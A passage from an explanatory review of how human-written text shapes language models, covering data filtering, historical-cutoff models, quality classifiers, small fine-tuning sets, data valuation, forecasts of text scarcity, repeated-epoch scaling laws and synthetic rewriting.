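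When a newspaper's pages are removed, a model can still learn about the same events from other pages, but when every page on a subject is removed, it has nothing to learn from. The two experiments are not fully comparable, though, because O'Brien and colleagues tested exactly the knowledge they had removed, while most of the tests after the website deletion were general. Performance on questions about the deleted *New York Times* articles did fall, but only slightly.

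Filtering works less well on habits of expression than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They speculate that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge and can survive the loss of the most obvious examples. If so, a model's sense of how people write and behave should be much harder to remove than its knowledge of virology.

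### Leaving out the last century

A date limit on training text removes the recent part of every subject and everyone who wrote about it. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent came from digitised books in Harvard's library, and the rest included parliamentary debates and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

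TypewriterLM answered 43.3 per cent of the easier ARC questions correctly. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many parameters, scored 77.4 per cent, and GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 50.8 per cent. The century missing from TypewriterLM's training text may explain its lower score, but other possible reasons are that its historical corpus is small and full of scanning errors, and that the questions use modern language.

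A better test compares the same model's loss on events from different periods. Luo and colleagues measured loss per byte on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models' loss rose for events after their cutoff, while the loss of Llama 3.1, which has modern training data, stayed comparatively flat. Without this modern control, the rise might only mean that later descriptions are harder for any model to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, also notes that such a control is essential.

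These models also offer some evidence about how a corpus shapes a model's representation of its writers. Modern models lean towards modern vocabulary and style when researchers use them to study the past, and Luo and colleagues argue that asking them to imitate old prose doesn't fully remove this. Taking modern writers out of the corpus addresses the cause. But the measurements concern vocabulary and the predictability of events, so they don't show that TypewriterLM reasons as an educated person of 1913 would, let alone that it can distinguish the opinions of two such people.

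It is difficult to keep modern text out of the training data for a historical language model. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly names the American president in 1936. Old books carry modern catalogue entries and library stamps, and other later text can enter the data the same way. Post-training can also introduce modern text, because most instruction data comes from living people or current models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only responses made of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words. However, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand responses. People reviewed them for anachronisms, but the model still learned indirectly, through Claude Opus, from a little human data from after 1913.

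Similar projects now exist for other languages and periods. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. The recent cutoffs are useful for forecasting, because a model can't make a fair forecast of 2015 if it was trained on text about that year.

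### Can later training or documents fill the gap?

Fine-tuning restores a missing subject slowly. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology they had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The difference was clearest when the fine-tuning text was unrelated Wikipedia articles, which quickly restored the knowledge in models where it had been suppressed but not in filtered models. This suggests that the filtered models had never learned it. But 305 million tokens is less than a tenth of a per cent of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues say it isn't much in absolute terms.

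Adding data late in training can also help only partly with ordinary knowledge. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites a study of eight tasks in which continued pretraining repaired only some of the damage from outdated text. In the website experiment, Fan and colleagues restored the medical sites for the last 100 billion of 1.7 trillion tokens. Scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of health and science claims. Restoring the news sites had no consistent effect.

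Supplying a document along with the question works much better. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 biology questions, each based on a paper's abstract, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still find the answer in a technical passage, so the filter had left their language ability largely intact. The task was easy, though, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. A model that has to find its own documents must also know what to look for, and solving a hard problem in an unfamiliar subject takes more than finding one sentence.

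### Would larger models show the same effects?

All of these models are small by current standards. The main website comparison used 100 billion training tokens, about 0.3 per cent of the 36 trillion that Kandpal and colleagues give for Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Longer training may reveal losses that do not appear in short runs. When Fan and colleagues restored the medical sites in a run of 100 billion tokens, scores on the research questions did not improve (57.4 before, 57.0 after), but they did in the run of 1.7 trillion.

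Larger models also retain more from individual articles. On the *New York Times* questions, Qwen2.5 scored 24.4 with half a billion parameters and 36.4 with 7 billion. A frontier model could therefore lose more when a single publisher withdraws its articles.

Other evidence suggests that a larger model could lose less when text is removed from its training data. Ruis and colleagues found a stronger contrast between facts and reasoning in the larger model, which depended less on any particular document when it calculated. A model that reasons better might also work out a missing fact from related ones. Whether this would weaken biology filters is uncertain, since O'Brien and colleagues tested only models without instruction tuning, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Better reasoning is less likely to help with events after a training cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites a 2021 finding that scale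 alone doesn't fix that gap, though the models of that time were much weaker.

A full-size experiment would also run into a shortage of text. To train Comma on 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which beat it on most tests, was trained on 18 times as many tokens. If a frontier developer trained a model on openly licensed text and it turned out weaker, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from leaving out blogs and how much from repeating the same patents dozens of times.

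## What decides how much a piece of human data matters?

A model can learn much more from one text than from another of the same length. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured this by keeping the model and the training procedure fixed and changing only the selection of web pages. The pages came from crawls made before 2023, so people wrote nearly all of them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent, ranged from 35 to 44 per cent depending on details of the filter that selected the pages.

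### Accuracy and quality

Next-token training makes a model imitate its training text, including any spam or wrong dates. Developers remove much of the bad text with quality classifiers like the one for Apertus 1.5. Li and colleagues trained a small program called fastText to tell about 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 ordinary web pages, then used it to score web pages and kept the top 10 per cent. This raised the average score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 22 tests from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

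The choice of good examples makes a large difference. A larger model scored 41.0 when the examples combined answers to instructions with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. Part of the advantage may come from the question-and-answer format, which many of the tests share. People's own judgments of quality did little to help find useful pages.

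Developers can also build a filter from a large model's judgments. For FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades and kept the pages it scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on these pages scored 37 per cent on MMLU and 57 per cent on ARC, compared with 33 and 46 per cent for a model trained on the unfiltered data.

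It seems natural to assume that such filters work by finding text that resembles the good examples, but Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. An ideal classifier gives a page *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities say how common such a page is among the good examples and on the web. Suppose one type of page makes up 4 per cent of both. It scores 0.5. A second type makes up only 1 per cent of the good examples but 0.1 per cent of the web, and it scores 0.91. The filter picks the second type, although the first is four times as common among the good examples, because the second is so unlike ordinary web text.

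In their experiments, stricter filtering usually improved test scores, but it could make a model worse at predicting the good examples themselves. Training on the filtered web pages could also beat training on the good examples. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from better filtering than from paying for more good text, at least if the goal is to score well on school-style tests.

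Later filters use good examples chosen by experiment. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trains a model on each candidate set and uses as positive examples only the sets that significantly improve the model.

### What filters discard

FineWeb-Edu contains a smaller share of pages about business, entertainment and travel than the unfiltered collection. A model trained on it was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English and posts on Reddit and 4chan, according to *The FineWeb Datasets*. Few developers would mind losing 4chan, but the filter can't remove abuse without also removing dialect when both look unlike a textbook. FineWeb-Edu's developers chose the filter's threshold partly to limit the drop in HellaSwag scores. HellaSwag is the test of everyday situations on which models trained without blogs and hobby writing also did badly.

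The classifiers' scores depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Depending on the classifier, about 5 to 7 per cent of pages went from rejected to accepted. These figures are approximate because the rewriting may have introduced errors or changed some content. Still, a page that presents the same facts in a more personal voice is less likely to reach the training data.

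The writer's background can matter too. A 2022 study of articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, discussed in Held's Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, found topical and socioeconomic bias in quality scores. Strict filtering is also less practical in languages with less text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the top 10 per cent of Arabic pages left so little text that researchers repeated it ten times to fill a training run of 103 billion tokens.

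### Small sets with large effects

After pretraining, a very small amount of data can change a model a great deal. The best-known early demonstration is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sources such as Stack Exchange and the instruction site wikiHow, and wrote or lightly edited the other 250. Judges found the model's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 per cent of cases. The model also did better than one of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

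Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, applied the same idea to reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from existing competitions and exams, and had Google's Gemini write out the reasoning and answer for each. They then selected 1,000 of these examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, the model went from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples instead gave 16 correct answers.

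An automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the selected solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. So accuracy matters less for demonstrations of a method than for statements of fact, although correct solutions might have taught the model more.

### Variety

Similar examples push the model's parameters in the same direction, so once the first few have lowered the loss, the rest change little. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, where people ask about anything from physics to cooking, and another on 2,000 articles from wikiHow, where every title asks how to do something. The Stack Exchange model gave clearly better answers. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no further gain. The two sites differ in more than variety, and a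 chatbot graded the answers, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence that variety helps.

Variety alone is not enough. When Muennighoff and colleagues spread their 1,000 questions evenly across subjects and ignored difficulty, the model solved 8 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 11 for a random selection. With so few problems, that gap could easily be chance, but both results are well below 15.

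### Novelty

A model learns almost nothing from a token it already predicts with a probability of 0.99. Training pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so the push is 90 times weaker than for a token with a probability of 0.1.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations with more than one exchange. In ten test conversations, 15 of the model's 42 replies failed. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the same pretrained model, and only 1 of the new version's 46 replies failed. Thirty more dialogues would presumably do very little for a model that had already trained on thousands.

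But unfamiliar text is not always useful. Random characters stay unpredictable no matter how many the model sees, because they contain no pattern to learn. New facts can also do harm late in training. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more. A likely reason is that the model learns to answer confidently even when it has little knowledge to base an answer on.

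### Difficulty and expertise

Solutions to hard problems contain steps that easy problems don't require, such as abandoning an approach that has failed. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which cut the pool by about half, and then favoured questions with long solutions. Length was a useful guide even by itself. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, a model trained on the 1,000 longest solutions scored 59.6 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent for training on a random 1,000 and 57.6 per cent for the final selection.

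Expertise matters because a person who can't solve a problem can't write a good solution or notice a subtle error in one. The question pool for the s1 model included 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics, with handwritten solutions. But the model trained on Gemini's reasoning, so its results show the value of expert questions and don't measure the value of expert answers. Harder text also isn't better at every stage of training. The FineWeb developers prompted Llama 3 to look for school-level knowledge so that highly technical pages wouldn't crowd out the rest.

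### Agreement between annotators

Opposite labels on the same comparison pull the model in opposite directions. In the LIMA study, two crowd workers agreed on 82 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. Leaving ties aside, we would expect that rate if each worker independently picked the better answer 90 per cent of the time, because both would be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, a label with 90 per cent accuracy carries 0.53 bits of information. At 80 per cent accuracy it carries 0.28 bits, so a developer would need almost twice as many labels to get the same information.

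That calculation assumes that one answer really is better. If people disagree because they want different things, the minority's labels also contain information, which a majority vote discards. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the LIMA study, GPT-4's judgments were almost always consistent with each other, but their agreement with the crowd workers' was only 78 per cent. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that when three students graded each of 100 web pages for educational value, their grades averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. The study deliberately used pages that were easy to misjudge, so the typical gap is probably smaller. A classifier trained on the model's grades would learn to grade consistently high as well.

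### Timing

Later updates can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier, and developers usually make updates smaller towards the end of training so that the last text adjusts the model more finely. Many therefore save their best data for last. Li and colleagues finished their largest run on a mixture of 70 per cent web text, chosen with a stricter threshold, and 30 per cent mathematics, but did not report a run with the same data in a different order for comparison.

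*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) tested a late switch to filtered text by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text for 150,000 or 200,000 steps, then on filtered text for 50,000 more. The gains were similar to those from training on filtered text throughout. If this holds for larger models, good text matters more per page near the end of training, since using it for only a fraction of training was enough to get the benefit. But when Fan and colleagues restored news sites late in training, they saw no consistent improvement.

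### Do small sets only bring out existing abilities?

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest something similar for s1, whose starting model had already been trained on a lot of reasoning.

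LIMA's conversations support this, since most of its replies were acceptable before it had trained on any dialogues. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) test the idea more precisely in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They look for the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model. The program may contain compressed training examples, changes to the parameters or a prompt, and its length measures how much information the adaptation adds. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance, though a file that small could not teach English and arithmetic to an untrained network.

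The same experiments also count against the simple version of the hypothesis. Programs typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to get the best scores out of a model that had only been pretrained, while far shorter programs reached the same scores after post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work of finding it, so even a short program may have taken a long search to find. The 1,000 examples in s1, for instance, were selected from 59,000.

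*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that a base model given only the superficial part of alignment does worse than the fully aligned model on school mathematics and truthfulness. Critics, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of post-training. In the s1 comparison, a model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, while s1 reached 56.7 at best. R1 may have been a better teacher than Gemini, but more data probably helped too.

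So existing abilities explain why 1,000 examples can do so much, but they don't explain everything that post-training adds. Those abilities also don't have to come from pretraining. The s1 model was built on an instruction-tuned Qwen, so earlier post-training may have supplied some of its reasoning ability.

### Why value is marginal

The value of an example depends on what the model has already learned and on what the example replaces. Li and colleagues show this by replacing a third of the web text in a training mix with respected sources (Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, research papers and code from GitHub). When the web text was C4, a lightly filtered collection, the change raised the model's score from 23.7 to 25.9. When it was their own filtered collection, the change lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9, because the same sources now replaced better text.

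A simple case shows how much the value of extra examples can vary. Suppose a model's error rate on a skill is 10/√*n* after *n* examples. The model has trained on 100,000 examples of a common skill, such as summarising a news story, and 1,000 of a rare one, such as reading old land deeds. Its developer can afford 1,000 more examples of one or the other.

| | Common skill | Rare skill |
|---|---|---|
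| Examples before | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Error before | 3.16% | 31.6% |
| Error after 1,000 more | 3.15% | 22.4% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 0.016 | 9.3 |
| Share of users' requests | 99% | 1% |
| Reduction over all requests | 0.016 | 0.093 |

The 1,000 land-deed examples are worth about six times as much, even though only one request in a hundred concerns land deeds. They would be the worse purchase if fewer than about one request in 590 did. If the model already had 100,000 such examples, another 1,000 would reduce the error by only 0.016 points.

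The curve is invented, and real skills overlap. If learning to summarise news also helps a model read deeds, the gap is smaller than the table shows.

### What data valuation can measure

*Data valuation* estimates how much each example contributes to a model. The obvious method, retraining without the example and comparing the results, fails when examples duplicate each other. If two websites carry the same article and either copy is enough for the model to learn a fact, removing one changes nothing, so both get a value of zero.

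The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this by averaging an example's contribution over all the sets it could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, *S* is any set without example *i*, and *v* is the performance of a model trained on a given set. If the fact is worth 1 point, each copy adds 1 to an empty set and 0 to a set that already has the other copy, so its value is the average, 1/2.

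An exact calculation requires training a separate model on every possible set of documents. For 20 documents that means 1,048,576 models, so practical methods approximate. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) measures how much adding one example to the prompt raises the model's probability of giving the right response to a similar one. This avoids retraining, but an example can help as a hint without being useful as training data. Influence functions, described earlier, also avoid retraining, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them fragile and inaccurate in larger networks.

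These methods can still be useful for finding mislabelled examples or deciding which data to drop, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists such pruning among their main uses. Their exact rankings are less reliable because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data. *f-INE* (2025) cites work in which this randomness made the rankings highly inconsistent.

Even a perfect calculation depends on the choice of *v*. Tweets in African American English might be worth nothing if *v* is the model's score on a school science test, but a good deal if *v* is how well the model understands the people who write them. Changing *v* can substantially reorder the values, and a vague *v* leaves room for manipulation, according to research cited in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025). The choice matters most when money depends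 on the result. Under a Shapley scheme, a reporter's share would shrink each time another site copied the article. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats acknowledgment separately from causal influence, so a developer can credit or pay people for the use of their work without knowing how much it changed the model.

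## What if people supplied no new text?

In the mildest case, all existing books, web pages and programs would remain available, but people would add no new ones. Developers could still make models larger or train them on the same text again, but they would run short of text, and the text they had would become outdated.

### How much text exists

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues set out the calculation in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, and that an average page in Common Crawl has 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that makes about 438 trillion tokens. The inputs are all uncertain, especially the number of pages (100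 billion to 1,200 billion), so they simulate the total over the range of plausible values and get a median of 510 trillion.

They then estimate that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text without losing much performance, and they multiply the remainder because a model can train on the same text several times. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling it gives 306 trillion, close to the published figure. By this rough calculation, there are only about 100 trillion tokens of good text when each text is counted once.

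The forecast is for the year in which a single training run would use the whole stock. The training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, when the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would hold about 332 trillion by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combine this trend with a second projection, in which growth slows as computing power becomes harder to expand. Their median estimate is that the stock will be fully used in 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

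The date assumes that developers choose the model size that performs best for the computing power used in training. Many instead train a smaller model on more text because it costs less to run. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, Epoch AI expects the available text to be fully used by 2027.

The date the stock of text runs out depends less on the size of the stock than on how fast demand grows. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock half as large as estimated would run out only nine or ten months earlier. Outsiders can no longer track the growth of demand well, because OpenAI and Anthropic report sizes in such wide bands.

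The forecast has already changed once. In November 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It assumed that training data would mix web pages with curated sources such as books and papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. It also showed that repeating text in training did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Epoch AI has kept the 300 trillion figure since 2024.

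Private text would not postpone the date for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, enough for about another year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write text on this scale is hardly realistic either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

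### What another pass is worth

Each pass through the training text is called an *epoch*. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how quickly extra passes lose their value. Their law for the loss has three terms:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N'^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the uncertainty that no model can remove. The second term falls as the model gets larger, and the third as it trains on more data. *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. The primes mark effective quantities, which discount parameters beyond what the data can support and tokens that the model has already trained on. For data, the discount is

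$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant that they fitted at 15.4. Each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. For a corpus of 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
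|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | – |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,058 billion | 0.64 |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,517 billion | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 billion | Approaches 0 |

Training for four passes over the same text is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but forty passes are worth only about as much as one pass over fifteen times as much. In the largest direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion.

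The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because it lets extra passes become useless but never harmful. In practice a model eventually *overfits*: it memorises accidents of its training passages and gets worse at predicting others. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left such runs out of the fit where they could identify them. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for it instead. In its simplest form the penalty is

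$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a fitted constant. Twice as many repeats double the penalty, and so does a model twice as large on the same text.

The two laws lead to different models. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the predicted optimum is 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data under the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the law with the penalty. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the larger model had the lower perplexity, 17.7 against 19.3.

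*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) estimates the value of repetition without a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong trained models of each size on various amounts of fresh text, then worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after about four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300. The 2023 formula puts this point at about 25 passes. The comparison is rough because that formula discounts surplus parameters separately, but it suggests that heavy repetition is worth much less than the table implies.

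The best number of passes over a fixed corpus also falls as models grow. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Going over one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run.

Other kinds of text, such as code, can replace some of the repeated text in training. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the English text in a training mix with Python code, and the average score on 19 language tasks did not fall.

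### Getting more out of the same text

Overfitting depends on the training method as well as the data. One remedy is *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero during training, so that the model retains only patterns that continue to be useful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best model that could be trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual setting. Lovelace and colleagues found that increasing weight decay tenfold cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

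The other main remedy is an *ensemble*, in which the developer trains several models separately on the same text and averages their predictions. Each model starts from different random numbers and tends to pick up different patterns. With strong weight decay, the best single model in Kim and colleagues' experiments did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text. An ensemble of five such models raised this to 3.75 times. The paper's headline figure, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models.

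Work from 2026 goes further in the same direction:

- Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, adjust weight decay to the size of the model and the number of passes. Training on 100 million tokens, they reach a perplexity 14 per cent lower than the method of Lovelace and colleagues. Their loss also keeps falling as they spend more computing, because they can add models to the ensemble.
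- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hide random tokens in a second copy of each passage, which makes memorised wording less useful. They estimate that this is worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text, on top of strong weight decay.
- Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, save many versions of a model during training and average them. After 960 passes in total over 100 million tokens, they report the equivalent of 12.9 times as much text, measured against a public reference model.

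An ordinary ensemble of eight models already reached about 10 times on the measure used for the last figure. The full method raised the average score on three simple tests only from 64.4 to 66.0 per cent.

All these corpora are tiny. Two hundred million tokens is 0.002 per cent of 10 trillion, and Kim and colleagues tested their methods on at most 1.6 billion before extrapolating. Enough computing would also be hard to supply at full size, since 960 passes over 10 trillion tokens means processing 9.6 quadrillion. Even unlimited hardware would not solve the problem, because a model has to make its updates one after another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the theoretically best result can take too many successive updates to be practical.

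These methods are probably most useful in specialised subjects, where good text is already scarce. Kim and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from tuning, because the single model used an earlier study's settings and the ensemble's members used better ones. The eight models had already learned to read and write from Llama's original pretraining on far more text.

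### What old text cannot supply

Most of these experiments test the model on unused passages from the same collection as the training text. A low loss on those passages shows that the model has learned the collection well, but it doesn't measure how well the model would predict text written five years later. Extra passes over the old text can't teach the model about a later election result, new medicine or change in the law, because these facts can't be deduced from that text.

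If people supplied no new text, every new model would have the same cutoff, however large it was. TypewriterLM gives some idea of the harm this would do, since it was worse at predicting events after its 1913 cutoff.

Models would probably go out of date on software sooner than on most subjects. If the maintainers of a programming library rename a function after the cutoff, every tutorial in the corpus will still use the old name, and training on those tutorials again will only make the model more likely to use it. Language changes more slowly, but a model would still miss new words and new meanings of old ones.

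Developers can compensate by letting a model search for documents when answering questions. This could work well, since even the models whose biology data was filtered could answer questions from an abstract. But search engines do not reliably return the right document. The model must also first detect that its knowledge may be out of date, and then choose between an old page and a newer one that contradicts it.

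Search also depends on people writing newer pages. If they stopped publishing, it could find only old text and whatever machines record, such as prices, weather readings and the output of programs. A model could still make some corrections from these. For example, if it calls the renamed function by its old name, it gets an error message and can look through the installed code for the new one. It could not learn why the maintainers changed the name unless somebody had written down the reason.

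### How the supply is changing

Villalobos and colleagues assume in their forecast that the stock of human-written text grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year. They chose this range partly because the evidence conflicts. People keep creating pages, yet one method of measurement suggests that Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages disappear as new ones arrive. Estimates of the rate at which links stop working run from 2 to 16 per cent a year. Half of today's links would still work after 34 years at the lower rate, and after four years at the higher rate. The assumption that existing text stays in use therefore depends on archives such as Common Crawl, since the live web would not preserve it.

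Website owners are also closing off existing text. Fan and colleagues' collection shrank by 8 per cent when it left out sites that refused access. If the whole stock shrank by the same proportion, the forecast date would move by only about five weeks. Reliable reporting on recent events could shrink by much more, because reputable news sites are more likely to refuse.

Other text never reaches the public web. Programmers have posted far fewer questions on Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many presumably now ask a chatbot instead. The site had other problems too, so chatbots may not explain the whole decline. Any developer can train on answers posted to a public forum, but chatbot conversations are in one company's private logs. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some of their users' conversations, so this shift could give them new human text that open projects lack.

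Meanwhile, models produce large amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is not far from their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Most of the models' text stays in private conversations, but some ends up on web pages, where later crawlers collect it along with human writing.

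The share of new web pages written by models is hard to measure because detectors make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a detector flags 12 per cent of new pages, misses a tenth of the model-written ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. The true share is then (12 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 8 per cent. If the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of human pages, the true share is only 2.5 per cent. A detector's error rate on student essays may not hold for product descriptions or translated news. There is also no correct label for a page that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

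## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

Some model-written text enters training data by accident through web crawls, but developers also produce very large amounts of it on purpose. They can have a model *rewrite* human documents, for example as questions and answers, in which case most of the facts come from the documents. They can also give a *teacher model* little more than a topic and ask for a new text, in which case the facts come from what the teacher learned in its own training. Both kinds of synthetic data contain information inherited from human data, but they have performed quite differently in experiments.

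### Rewriting human documents

A rewriting pipeline usually begins with a quality classifier, which picks the web pages worth rewriting. A language model then rewrites each page according to a fixed instruction. The developers filter out failed outputs and mix the rest with ordinary web text. In an example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), a page traces the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, to American military work of the 1950s and 1960s. The model turns this into a question about the method's origin, with a short answer.

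NVIDIA used five rewriting instructions for *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a dataset made from Common Crawl. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists the outputs they asked for: varied questions with answers, a textbook-style passage, a condensed version, a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia, and a list of facts. It puts the rewritten text at two trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the developer Arcee's model Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text, produced by extending a rewriting method called BeyondWeb. The full pretraining mix has 20 trillion tokens, so about 40 per cent of it is synthetic if it includes all of this text.

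People still supply most of the content because they wrote the pages. Human data also influences the result through the rewriter and many of the classifiers. Even if developers left the original pages out of training, most of what the new model learned would still come from something a person wrote.

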